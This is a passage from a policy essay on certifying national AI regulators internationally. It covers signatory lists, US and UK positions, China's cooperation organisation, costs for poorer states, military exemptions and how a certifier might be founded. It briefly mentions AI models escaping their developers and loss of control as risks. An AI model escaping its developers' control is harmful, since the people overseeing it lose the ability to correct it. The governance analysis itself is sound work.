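The Finnish list had 20 signatory countries on 21 September and 21 the next day. They include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most signatories would therefore be asking mainly for oversight of other countries' companies.

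A missing signature does not prove opposition. In November the United Kingdom promised to work more closely with Norway, whose prime minister heads the list of signatories, on AI, including its international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, France backed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The Next Web reported that the declaration promises outside testing of models "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

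The US government does not want a new body. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington would press other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create AI oversight bodies. The United States does join AI agreements that serve other purposes. In November it agreed with eight partners to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

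The EU hopes that American policy will soften now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. Congress could pass a law creating the federal AI regulator that a certifier would need to audit. But the softening could take a while, because the president conducts negotiations with other governments and Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029.

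Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories ask the EU to back Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its members agree to peer reviews of their financial regulation. If Canada means to copy this arrangement, its board would judge states' oversight, though peer review alone would not produce a certificate.

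The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is also looking back to 2009, when Britain last chaired the G20 and Gordon Brown gathered rich countries to strengthen financial regulation. Burnham hopes to repeat this, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Britain takes over the presidency later in December. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

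So far, Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact provides only for judging companies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the wrong hands. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Those standards might eventually specify what regulators must do, but the announcement does not mention auditing regulators.

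Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China. Britain has another weakness as a sponsor, because it wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Ministers could then write the British law to fit the agreed standard. Until they do, Britain would be asking other countries to meet a standard it would probably fail.

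China has gone further than anyone else in setting up an organisation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and its president unveiled it a year later. That November, China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the founding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation is meant to help countries benefit from AI, build capacity in the Global South and promote fair international governance, none of which requires it to judge states.

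Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that it should do more, by setting binding safety standards and monitoring compliance. Under Huang's plan, members would first agree on a broad treaty and then add firmer duties in separate protocols as consensus allowed. A protocol on auditing regulators would fit this plan, but Huang does not propose one, and the members have not adopted the plan.

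In May, OpenAI supported a different body, led by the United States and with China as a member. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It would probably judge companies' products, since benchmarks measure models, but it is unclear from the article whether it would also judge governments. The United States, however, is lobbying against new bodies.

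In a joint statement that Fortune (2026) reported in July, employees of several rival AI companies also asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. A certifier could use such tools to check what regulators told it.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera reported that he wanted independent oversight to back it. That oversight could mean inspectors of companies or auditors of governments.

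### States without frontier companies

To be certified, most countries would have to prove that they can regulate an industry they do not have. Stauffacher writes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator, and many lack even basic data-protection rules.

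A certifier could make it easy for states with little AI development to join. If nobody in a country trains large models or runs a large data centre, the government could declare this, pass a short law requiring a licence for any future project, and receive a simple certificate. The IAEA has a similar arrangement, the small quantities protocol, which suspends most detailed safeguards procedures for states with very little nuclear material. The simple certificate would have to lapse when a company began building a large data centre in the country. Otherwise, companies would move to these countries to avoid scrutiny.

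A full certificate would be harder to justify, especially for a country that exports little AI. Suppose an adequate regulator costs $20 million a year. A country that exports $10 billion worth of AI products a year would spend 0.2 per cent of its income from those exports on the regulator, but a country that exports $50 million worth would spend 40 per cent. If ten of these small exporters shared one regulator, each would pay $2 million, or 4 per cent. Several eastern Caribbean states already share an aviation authority. Accepting the IAIO's offer to monitor companies would reduce a state's costs further, and training from the certifier could help the state build its own staff.

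Such countries would also risk exclusion from foreign markets. Suppose companies in Nairobi and Paris each adapt the same open Chinese model to advise farmers in Swahili. If France has a certificate and Kenya does not, importing states would admit the French product and reject the Kenyan one, although both might be equally safe. The rule would protect the French company from competition, even if nobody intended that. A certifier could avoid this particular unfairness by exempting developers who make only small changes to an existing model.

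Stauffacher argues that most countries will not accept binding rules if the states that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder" behind them. Stauffacher proposes promising access to AI in the same agreement that sets out the safety duties. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states similarly gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Many governments in the Global South think the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise, so Stauffacher wants the help with AI to be funded and to arrive early.

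The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging example. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the main controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, and a special fund paid for much of the cost of switching. An AI certifier could also offer extra time and funding. The extra time would be riskier for AI than for these chemicals, because a dangerous model could appear and spread within months. But few of the countries receiving it are likely to produce such a model soon.

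These states also have some bargaining power. The September call, which Kenya and South Africa signed, includes a promise not to widen the gap in access to AI and a request that expertise reach every region. China's organisation prioritises capacity in the Global South. A government that can choose between the two can hold out for substantial help with its regulator rather than a short training course.

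### Military and state projects

Huang's design, like the 2023 one, excludes military AI, which Huang would regulate through separate treaties. Governments would probably refuse an audit that covered their armed forces, so without this exemption the great powers would be even less likely to join.

The certificate would still be useful for ordinary trade despite the exemption. If Estmark's army trains a model and keeps it, no foreign customer buys that model, and customers can still learn something from the certificate about how Estmark supervises the models it sells. The exemption causes a problem if the army's model later becomes a commercial product. A sensible rule would require such a model to pass every civilian test before anyone outside the government could use it. The AI Authority might have to test it without the records it would normally get during training, because the army could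 keep those secret.

The certificate would be a poor guide to some other dangers. A model that escapes from its developers, or helps someone to build a weapon, can harm other countries without going on sale. Suppose Estmark's AI Authority catches 70 per cent of serious breaches in civilian projects. If the government moved projects responsible for 40 per cent of all serious breaches under the military exemption, the Authority would catch only 42 per cent of the total (0.7 × 60). If the government moved the most dangerous projects, responsible for 80 per cent of breaches, the share would fall to 14 per cent. The auditors could not tell whether the army had good safety rules of its own.

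In both cases Estmark could keep its certificate, because the quality of its civilian oversight would not have changed. Corvane might even ask the government to take over a project to escape the Authority. The temptation would be strongest in the United States and China, which have large armed forces and leading AI companies. If either government took over its leading laboratories, it could hold a certificate that covered hardly any of its most advanced work.

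Commercial infrastructure already serves both civilian and military purposes. Stauffacher writes that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the computing capacity there was supporting one side's military operations. The outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Auditors therefore could not classify a whole data centre as either civilian or military. They would need to classify individual projects or count the computing hours each kind of work uses.

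Nuclear safeguards show how a certifier might accommodate the exemption. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from safeguards have each signed a voluntary agreement letting the IAEA apply them to civilian facilities that the state lists. This brought the United States and China into the system, though the IAEA's conclusions about them cover only the material it safeguards. An AI certificate could be similarly limited and include the share of the country's large-scale computing that it covers. If that share fell from 95 to 20 per cent, other governments would know how little assurance the certificate gave, even if they learned nothing about the projects behind the change.

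Some governments would consider even that figure a military secret. They could report a range, such as "more than half", which would still reveal a takeover of most of the industry. A state that refused to give even a range would be asking other countries to trust a certificate without knowing how much it covered.

### A club or a universal body

The founding members would largely determine what the certifier could do. This is a reason for caution about beginning with whichever states are willing, even though the great-power objection makes that option attractive.

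| Founding members | Speed | Legitimacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | Slow | Highest, if all have a real say | Every regulator in principle |
| EU, UK, Canada and similar countries | Fairly fast | Reasonable, if others can join | Large markets but few of the leading companies |
| United States and its allies | Fast if Washington wanted it | Low in China and much of the Global South | Most leading companies, but not China's |
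| United States and China | Fast only after a political change | Low among everyone left out | Most frontier AI, in just two countries |

A universal body is slow mainly because so many governments want different things from it. Huang notes that the IAEA's Statute took many years to conclude and that members at different stages of development have often deadlocked. Equal votes would give states in the Global South real influence, which Huang favours. They would also let countries with no frontier AI companies write rules for the few that have them, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

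The second row of the table is the most realistic in December 2026, since many of those governments have already signed something similar. Such a club could use access to its markets to press American companies. But FATF was effective because the United States was a founding member and foreign banks feared losing access to dollars. A club without the United States would have neither advantage and would be trying to influence the main supplier of AI from outside.

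Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split AI standards and disrupt supply chains. The split would also threaten certification standards. If Estmark failed an audit by one certifier, it could apply to the other. Each certifier would therefore have a reason to be lenient with applicants to keep members. The two could limit the damage by agreeing on a common minimum standard, even if they never recognised each other's certificates.

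The universal route also carries a risk that Chan and Alden call hollowness, meaning that new UN mechanisms might have little substance. Stauffacher tries to avoid this by keeping the binding rules very narrow. They would cover only loss of control and the use of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm, and would apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations to train and were far more capable than earlier ones. Everything else would stay voluntary or national. Stauffacher bases this on the agreement after 2008 to set special standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, while governments kept control of other banking rules.

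The same limit would make universal certification more practical, though Stauffacher does not propose auditing regulators. Most countries would have no models above the threshold and would need only the simple certificate, so the certifier could spend nearly all its time on a few regulators. That would reduce the cost for poor states and the number of auditors needed. It would not help persuade the United States or China to accept certification, since their regulators would be among the first examined.

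A crisis might persuade reluctant states to accept being judged, and a club that had already audited its own members could then offer a tested procedure. Chatham House urges governments and companies to prepare for a crisis now. Governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. But that convention only required states to report accidents that might affect other countries. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which set up reviews of how each country regulates its nuclear power plants, until 1994.
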